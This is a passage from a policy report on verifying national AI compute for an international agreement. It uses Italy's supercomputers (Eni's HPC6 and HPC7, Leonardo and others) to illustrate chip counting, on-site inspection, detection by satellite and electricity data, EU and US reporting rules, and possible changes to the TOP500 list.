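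It is less clear whether Eni still runs HPC5. TOP500's *HPC5* ranks the machine 53rd in November 2025, but when Eni (2026) announced in June that it had passed 1 exaflop/s, it counted only HPC6 and HPC7. Eni may have retired HPC5, or may have left it out because it would add only 3% to the total.

The table shows the third step for eight Italian machines. For the older ones, it assumes four V100s per node in HPC5 and Marconi-100, and two Nvidia P100s per node in HPC4. All of these totals divide exactly.

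| Machine | Owner or operator | Chips implied by the entry | H100-equivalents | Question for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | Eni | 13,736 MI300As | 13,600 | How many chips were left out of the run? |
| HPC6 | Eni | 13,320 MI250Xs | 5,200 | How many chips were left out of the run? |
| Leonardo | EuroHPC and CINECA | 13,824 custom A100s | 5,000 | Has anyone added chips since 2023? |
| HPC5 | Eni | 7,280 V100s | 900 | Is it still running? |
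| Pitagora | CINECA | 672 H100s | 700 | Does it share a site with Leonardo? |
| Marconi-100 | CINECA | 3,952 V100s | 500 | Who has the chips now? |
| Peano | AI4I, a research institute | About 144 H200s and B200s | 250 | How many of each chip does it have? |
| HPC4 | Eni | 3,170 P100s | 60 | Is it still running? |

Peano is the only system that required a guess. TOP500's *Peano* lists 23,776 cores and a mixture of H200s and B200s. Sixteen servers with four H200s each and ten with eight B200s each would account for every core and about 95% of the theoretical peak, with the host processors supplying the rest of the peak. Another mixture might also fit, so the institute would have to confirm the numbers.

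HPC4 has thousands of chips but the AI capacity of only about 60 H100s, because its P100s predate tensor cores. A high threshold would exclude it, but it would still need monitoring under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limit, which is the equivalent of 16 H100s.

The fifth step would add any Italian machine that has never been on the list. Procurement notices are a good source for CINECA because it is a public centre, but they are a poor source for Eni, which can buy a supercomputer without a public tender. The sixth step is weak for a single country because Epoch AI's ownership estimates concentrate on the world's largest buyers. HPE supplied both of Eni's newest machines, so AMD's sales records may show HPE as the customer instead of Eni, and the checker would also need HPE's delivery records.

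### Eni's missing chips

Eni has published enough about HPC7 to check the chip count implied by its TOP500 entry. It reports 3,480 nodes with four MI300As each, or 13,920 chips. The entry implies 13,736, which is 184 chips (46 nodes) fewer.

The theoretical peak in HPC7's entry supports the lower figure, 13,736, as the number of chips used in the run. Each MI300A in El Capitan contributes 62.69 teraflop/s to that machine's Rpeak. At that rate, 13,736 chips would have a peak of 861 petaflop/s, which matches HPC7's entry, while 13,920 would have a peak of 873. Eni's press release gives the larger number of chips with the smaller peak, so the company probably took the peak from its TOP500 submission.

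The 46 nodes are only 1.3% of the machine and were most likely spares or under repair. But their 184 MI300As have almost the same AI capacity as 184 H100s, which is more than eleven times the institute's limit, so under a strict agreement someone would have to go and see them.

Eni's other publicity shows why a signed declaration is necessary. Eni's *HPC7, supercomputer at the service of energy* gives both "almost 3,400" nodes and "3,480 total CPUs". Every MI300A contains CPU cores, so 3,480 must be the number of nodes, which contradicts "almost 3,400". For HPC6, World Oil's *Eni's new HPC6, the world's first industrial-use supercomputer* (2024) reports over 3,400 nodes and nearly 14,000 GPUs. The TOP500 entry implies 3,330 nodes, so it omits at least 71 nodes with 284 chips. A rounded figure such as "nearly 14,000" is fine for a press release, but a baseline needs the exact number.

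### Which Italian machines are scientific

Two of Italy's top three machines belong to Eni, an oil and gas company. They supply 81% of the three machines' combined LINPACK performance and 79% of their combined AI capacity. If an agreement exempts scientific machines, most of Italy's exemption depends on whether Eni's machines count as scientific.

They arguably do. Eni uses HPC7 to model fluids underground, study CO₂ storage, develop batteries and simulate the plasma in fusion reactors, all of which would count as science at a university. Eni also uses the machine for commercial exploration and to develop its own AI, and it is opening its computers and AI services to other companies, start-ups and research centres.

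Without the older machines that may have been retired, the table totals about 24,700 H100-equivalents. A rule that exempted machines with public or research owners would cover Leonardo, Pitagora and Peano, which together have 5,900, or 24% of the total. It would exempt Peano even though AI4I's *Peano joins the TOP500* (2026) describes it as built for AI as well as high-performance computing. A rule that exempted simulation by any owner would add Eni's 18,800 and cover nearly everything in the table.

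Neither rule is safe by itself. At half its 16-bit peak, HPC7 could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 41 hours. A start-up with a few days of access could break the institute's draft limit on a machine used for geology the rest of the year. It would be better to declare every machine, whoever owns it, and attach the lighter rules to particular uses. Eni would then have to use its job records to show that the hours it claimed for simulation were used for that.

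The agreement would need to specify who declares a shared machine such as Leonardo. Balci notes that the TOP500 assigns each machine to the country that hosts it, although many European countries pay for EuroHPC's computers and use them. The simplest rule is for the host country to report the machine, because inspectors need that government's permission to enter. The other funders could report their shares separately, as a check. Il Sole 24 Ore's list of Italian entries also includes a machine belonging to the European Space Agency, an intergovernmental body, so the agreement would have to require Italy to report that one too.

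Inspectors could cover about nine tenths of the AI capacity in the table with two visits. HPC6 and HPC7 are both in Eni's data centre at Ferrera Erbognone, south-west of Milan, and Leonardo is in Bologna.

Inspectors can check each site by opening a random sample of nodes instead of every cabinet. Suppose 5% of HPC7's 3,480 nodes were empty or held different chips from those declared. If inspectors opened 59 nodes chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad node, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, or about 0.05. If only 1% of the nodes were bad, inspectors would have to open nearly 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

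### What satellites, electricity data and public documents can add

Italy publishes unusually good information about its large computers. In a country that didn't, the fifth and sixth steps would depend on outside evidence.

Epoch AI catalogues the largest AI data centres by finding candidates in public reports and checking them against building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the facilities identified this way house 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the chips to an owner, so it is much easier to find out who bought a chip than where it is. The catalogue covers only very large sites, and a more thorough search would find more.

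Satellites detect cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs only around 2,000 square metres of floor. Cooling towers normally belong to much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. The clue disappears as the cluster gets smaller:

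| AI capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres at or above this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

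Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single test of an image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four below it, which all drew 3.2 megawatts or less. The test therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, such as Leonardo, which used 7.5 megawatts in its LINPACK run. HPC6 and HPC7 used about 17 megawatts together, enough to make Eni's site detectable even if Eni had never published anything.

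Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. An owner could, for example, put the chips in a large factory where heavy cooling is normal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. If further research traced most of the 4.5 million chips that have no named owner, they estimate that about a million would remain, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

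Electricity records are useful for finding a site but poor for estimating what is in it. Utilities know who takes 10 megawatts around the clock. A 100-kilowatt cluster is much harder to pick out, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much. Even where the power is known exactly, it doesn't give the number of chips:

| Machine | Power during LINPACK (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
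|---|---|---|
| HPC7 | 8.7 | 1,560 |
| Leonardo | 7.5 | 670 |
| HPC6 | 8.5 | 610 |
| HPC5 | 2.3 | 410 |

HPC6 and HPC7 draw almost the same power in the same building, but HPC7 has 2.6 times the AI capacity. An owner could therefore multiply a site's capacity by replacing old chips with new ones, without changing its electricity use. Electricity data can still expose a large omission, such as when a site declares one megawatt of computers but draws ten.

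Public documents can give the number of chips directly. A contract notice names the buyer, the supplier and usually the price, and the technical documents may specify the number of nodes. But the notice describes an order, which the buyer may later change, as often happens with a machine that takes years to build. A contract for "computing services" may not mention hardware at all. Grant records are even vaguer, though they help to find small university clusters that no ranking includes. Scientific papers show that a machine worked and often give its node count, though the count may be out of date, as LineShine's probably was.

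People who work at a site can often answer questions that documents leave open. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. They also describe a way to locate chips, in which servers in known places send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. Because this method requires new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer in its place from somewhere else, the first baseline will have to rely on people to count chips.

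### Official reporting in the European Union and the United States

A treaty baseline would be easier to set up if governments already collected the information. The EU collects some of it for energy policy, and the United States briefly planned to collect it for AI.

Under rules adopted in 2024, operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy and water use to a European database every year. Centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only totals, not figures for individual sites.

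The European Commission published the next stage on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) describes a common rating scheme for individual data centres above 500 kilowatts, with labels for energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, on-site clean power and the ability to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the regulation, so it could not take effect before late November. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028.

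The EU may later set minimum standards for data centres. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) invites comments until 14 December, and *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a legislative proposal is planned for the second quarter of 2027.

The 500-kilowatt threshold would suit an AI agreement quite well. It equals roughly 500 H100s, at about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the sites of all three large Italian machines are far above it. But the scheme's content would not be suitable, because it covers energy and water rather than chips, and a bank's data centre and an AI cluster could have the same rating. The simplest improvement would be to ask for the model and number of accelerators on the form that operators must already fill in. National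 authorities could then compare the answers with the power figures for the same site. Operators would probably object that chip counts are commercially sensitive, but the existing database already keeps data on individual sites confidential.

The American plan was closer to what an agreement would need. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large AI cluster to report it, including its location and computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had fast internal networking and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final, which removed the legal basis for the reports.

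Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision, about 200 times the EU's threshold. No machine in the TOP500's top ten would have reached that speed at 16-bit precision; the largest, Aurora, peaks at about 5.3 × 10^19. But the order also counted integer operations, and Intel lists Aurora's accelerators as twice as fast with 8-bit integers, which would have put the machine just above the limit. xAI's Colossus would have exceeded the limit at either precision.

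A revived American scheme would need a lower threshold and a stated precision to supply a baseline of scientific machines. It would also need a stronger legal basis than an executive order, which the next president can quickly cancel, so a treaty partner might reasonably ask for a statute.

### Changing the list or keeping it independent

The TOP500's compilers could make the list much more useful for building a baseline with four changes. They could publish the exact model and number of accelerators in each machine, listing the number installed separately from the number used in the benchmark run. They could add each machine's peak low-precision performance, at a stated precision and without sparsity. They could require every entry to name its site and town. And they could ask owners to report when a machine is switched off and what happens to its chips.

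Adding chip counts would take almost no extra work, because submitters already have to state the number of processors. Publishing that number would save outsiders from calculating it by division, which introduces errors, and would have settled the question about HPC7's 184 chips in June. The low-precision peak would be nearly as easy to add, because anyone can look it up from the chip model.

Getting owners to name their sites is harder, because some stay anonymous on purpose and a strict rule might lose their entries. Owners don't object to reporting that a machine has been retired, but they have no reason to do it. TOP500 now only invites these notices. The compilers could instead require owners to confirm each entry once a year, and mark any entries that aren't confirmed. An inspector would then know which machines to ask about first.

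These reforms would improve the entries, but the list would still omit machines whose owners don't submit them, and B300 and TPU clusters that can't score well on LINPACK. The compilers could add a second ranking based on theoretical peak performance at low precision, which requires no benchmark run. But anyone could then claim a large machine without showing that it works, which is the problem the compilers set out to avoid in 1993.

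A more ambitious version would make the TOP500 itself the official declaration. Governments would require owners to submit, and inspectors would work from the published entries. Its one real advantage is that anyone could read the baseline, and researchers and journalists might notice what inspectors missed. But many governments would not accept publishing the location and size of every cluster, and the compilers have no staff to enforce a duty to report. China would also have an obvious reason to object to using the list as a treaty register, because one of the compilers' institutions, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is funded by the U.S. Department of Energy.

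The larger risk is that owners would stop submitting. If a LINPACK result could count against a national limit or bring a penalty, owners' lawyers would want to approve it first, and many would advise against sending it. The experience with China suggests that fear of sanctions alone can keep large machines off the list. If submission were compulsory, the list would contain what governments chose to declare, and inspectors would lose an independent source to check those declarations against.

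In the earlier example, a list covering 30% of a country's machines had a 97% chance of exposing a government that omitted ten machines at random. The chance falls to 65% if the list covers 10% of machines, and to 40% if it covers 5%. So a list that owners trust is more useful to an inspector than one with better data fields but a third as many entries.

It therefore seems better to keep the TOP500 independent and create a separate, compulsory and confidential declaration. The compilers could still add chip counts and yearly confirmation, which would also help their ordinary readers. Inspectors would use the list only to check what governments declared.

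Keeping the two apart wouldn't remove the risk completely, since owners would know that inspectors read the list. But an honest owner would already have declared the machine, so inspectors would learn nothing new from a public entry. The owner might still worry about a mismatch like Eni's, where both figures may be correct but one includes spares. The agreement could therefore provide that a difference between a declaration and a TOP500 entry leads to a question and an inspection, but is not itself a violation.

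The inspecting agency, or anyone preparing for one, should also save copies of every edition and every machine's page well before negotiations start. The list's operator can delete entries at will, and an owner with something to hide would have good reason to request a deletion.
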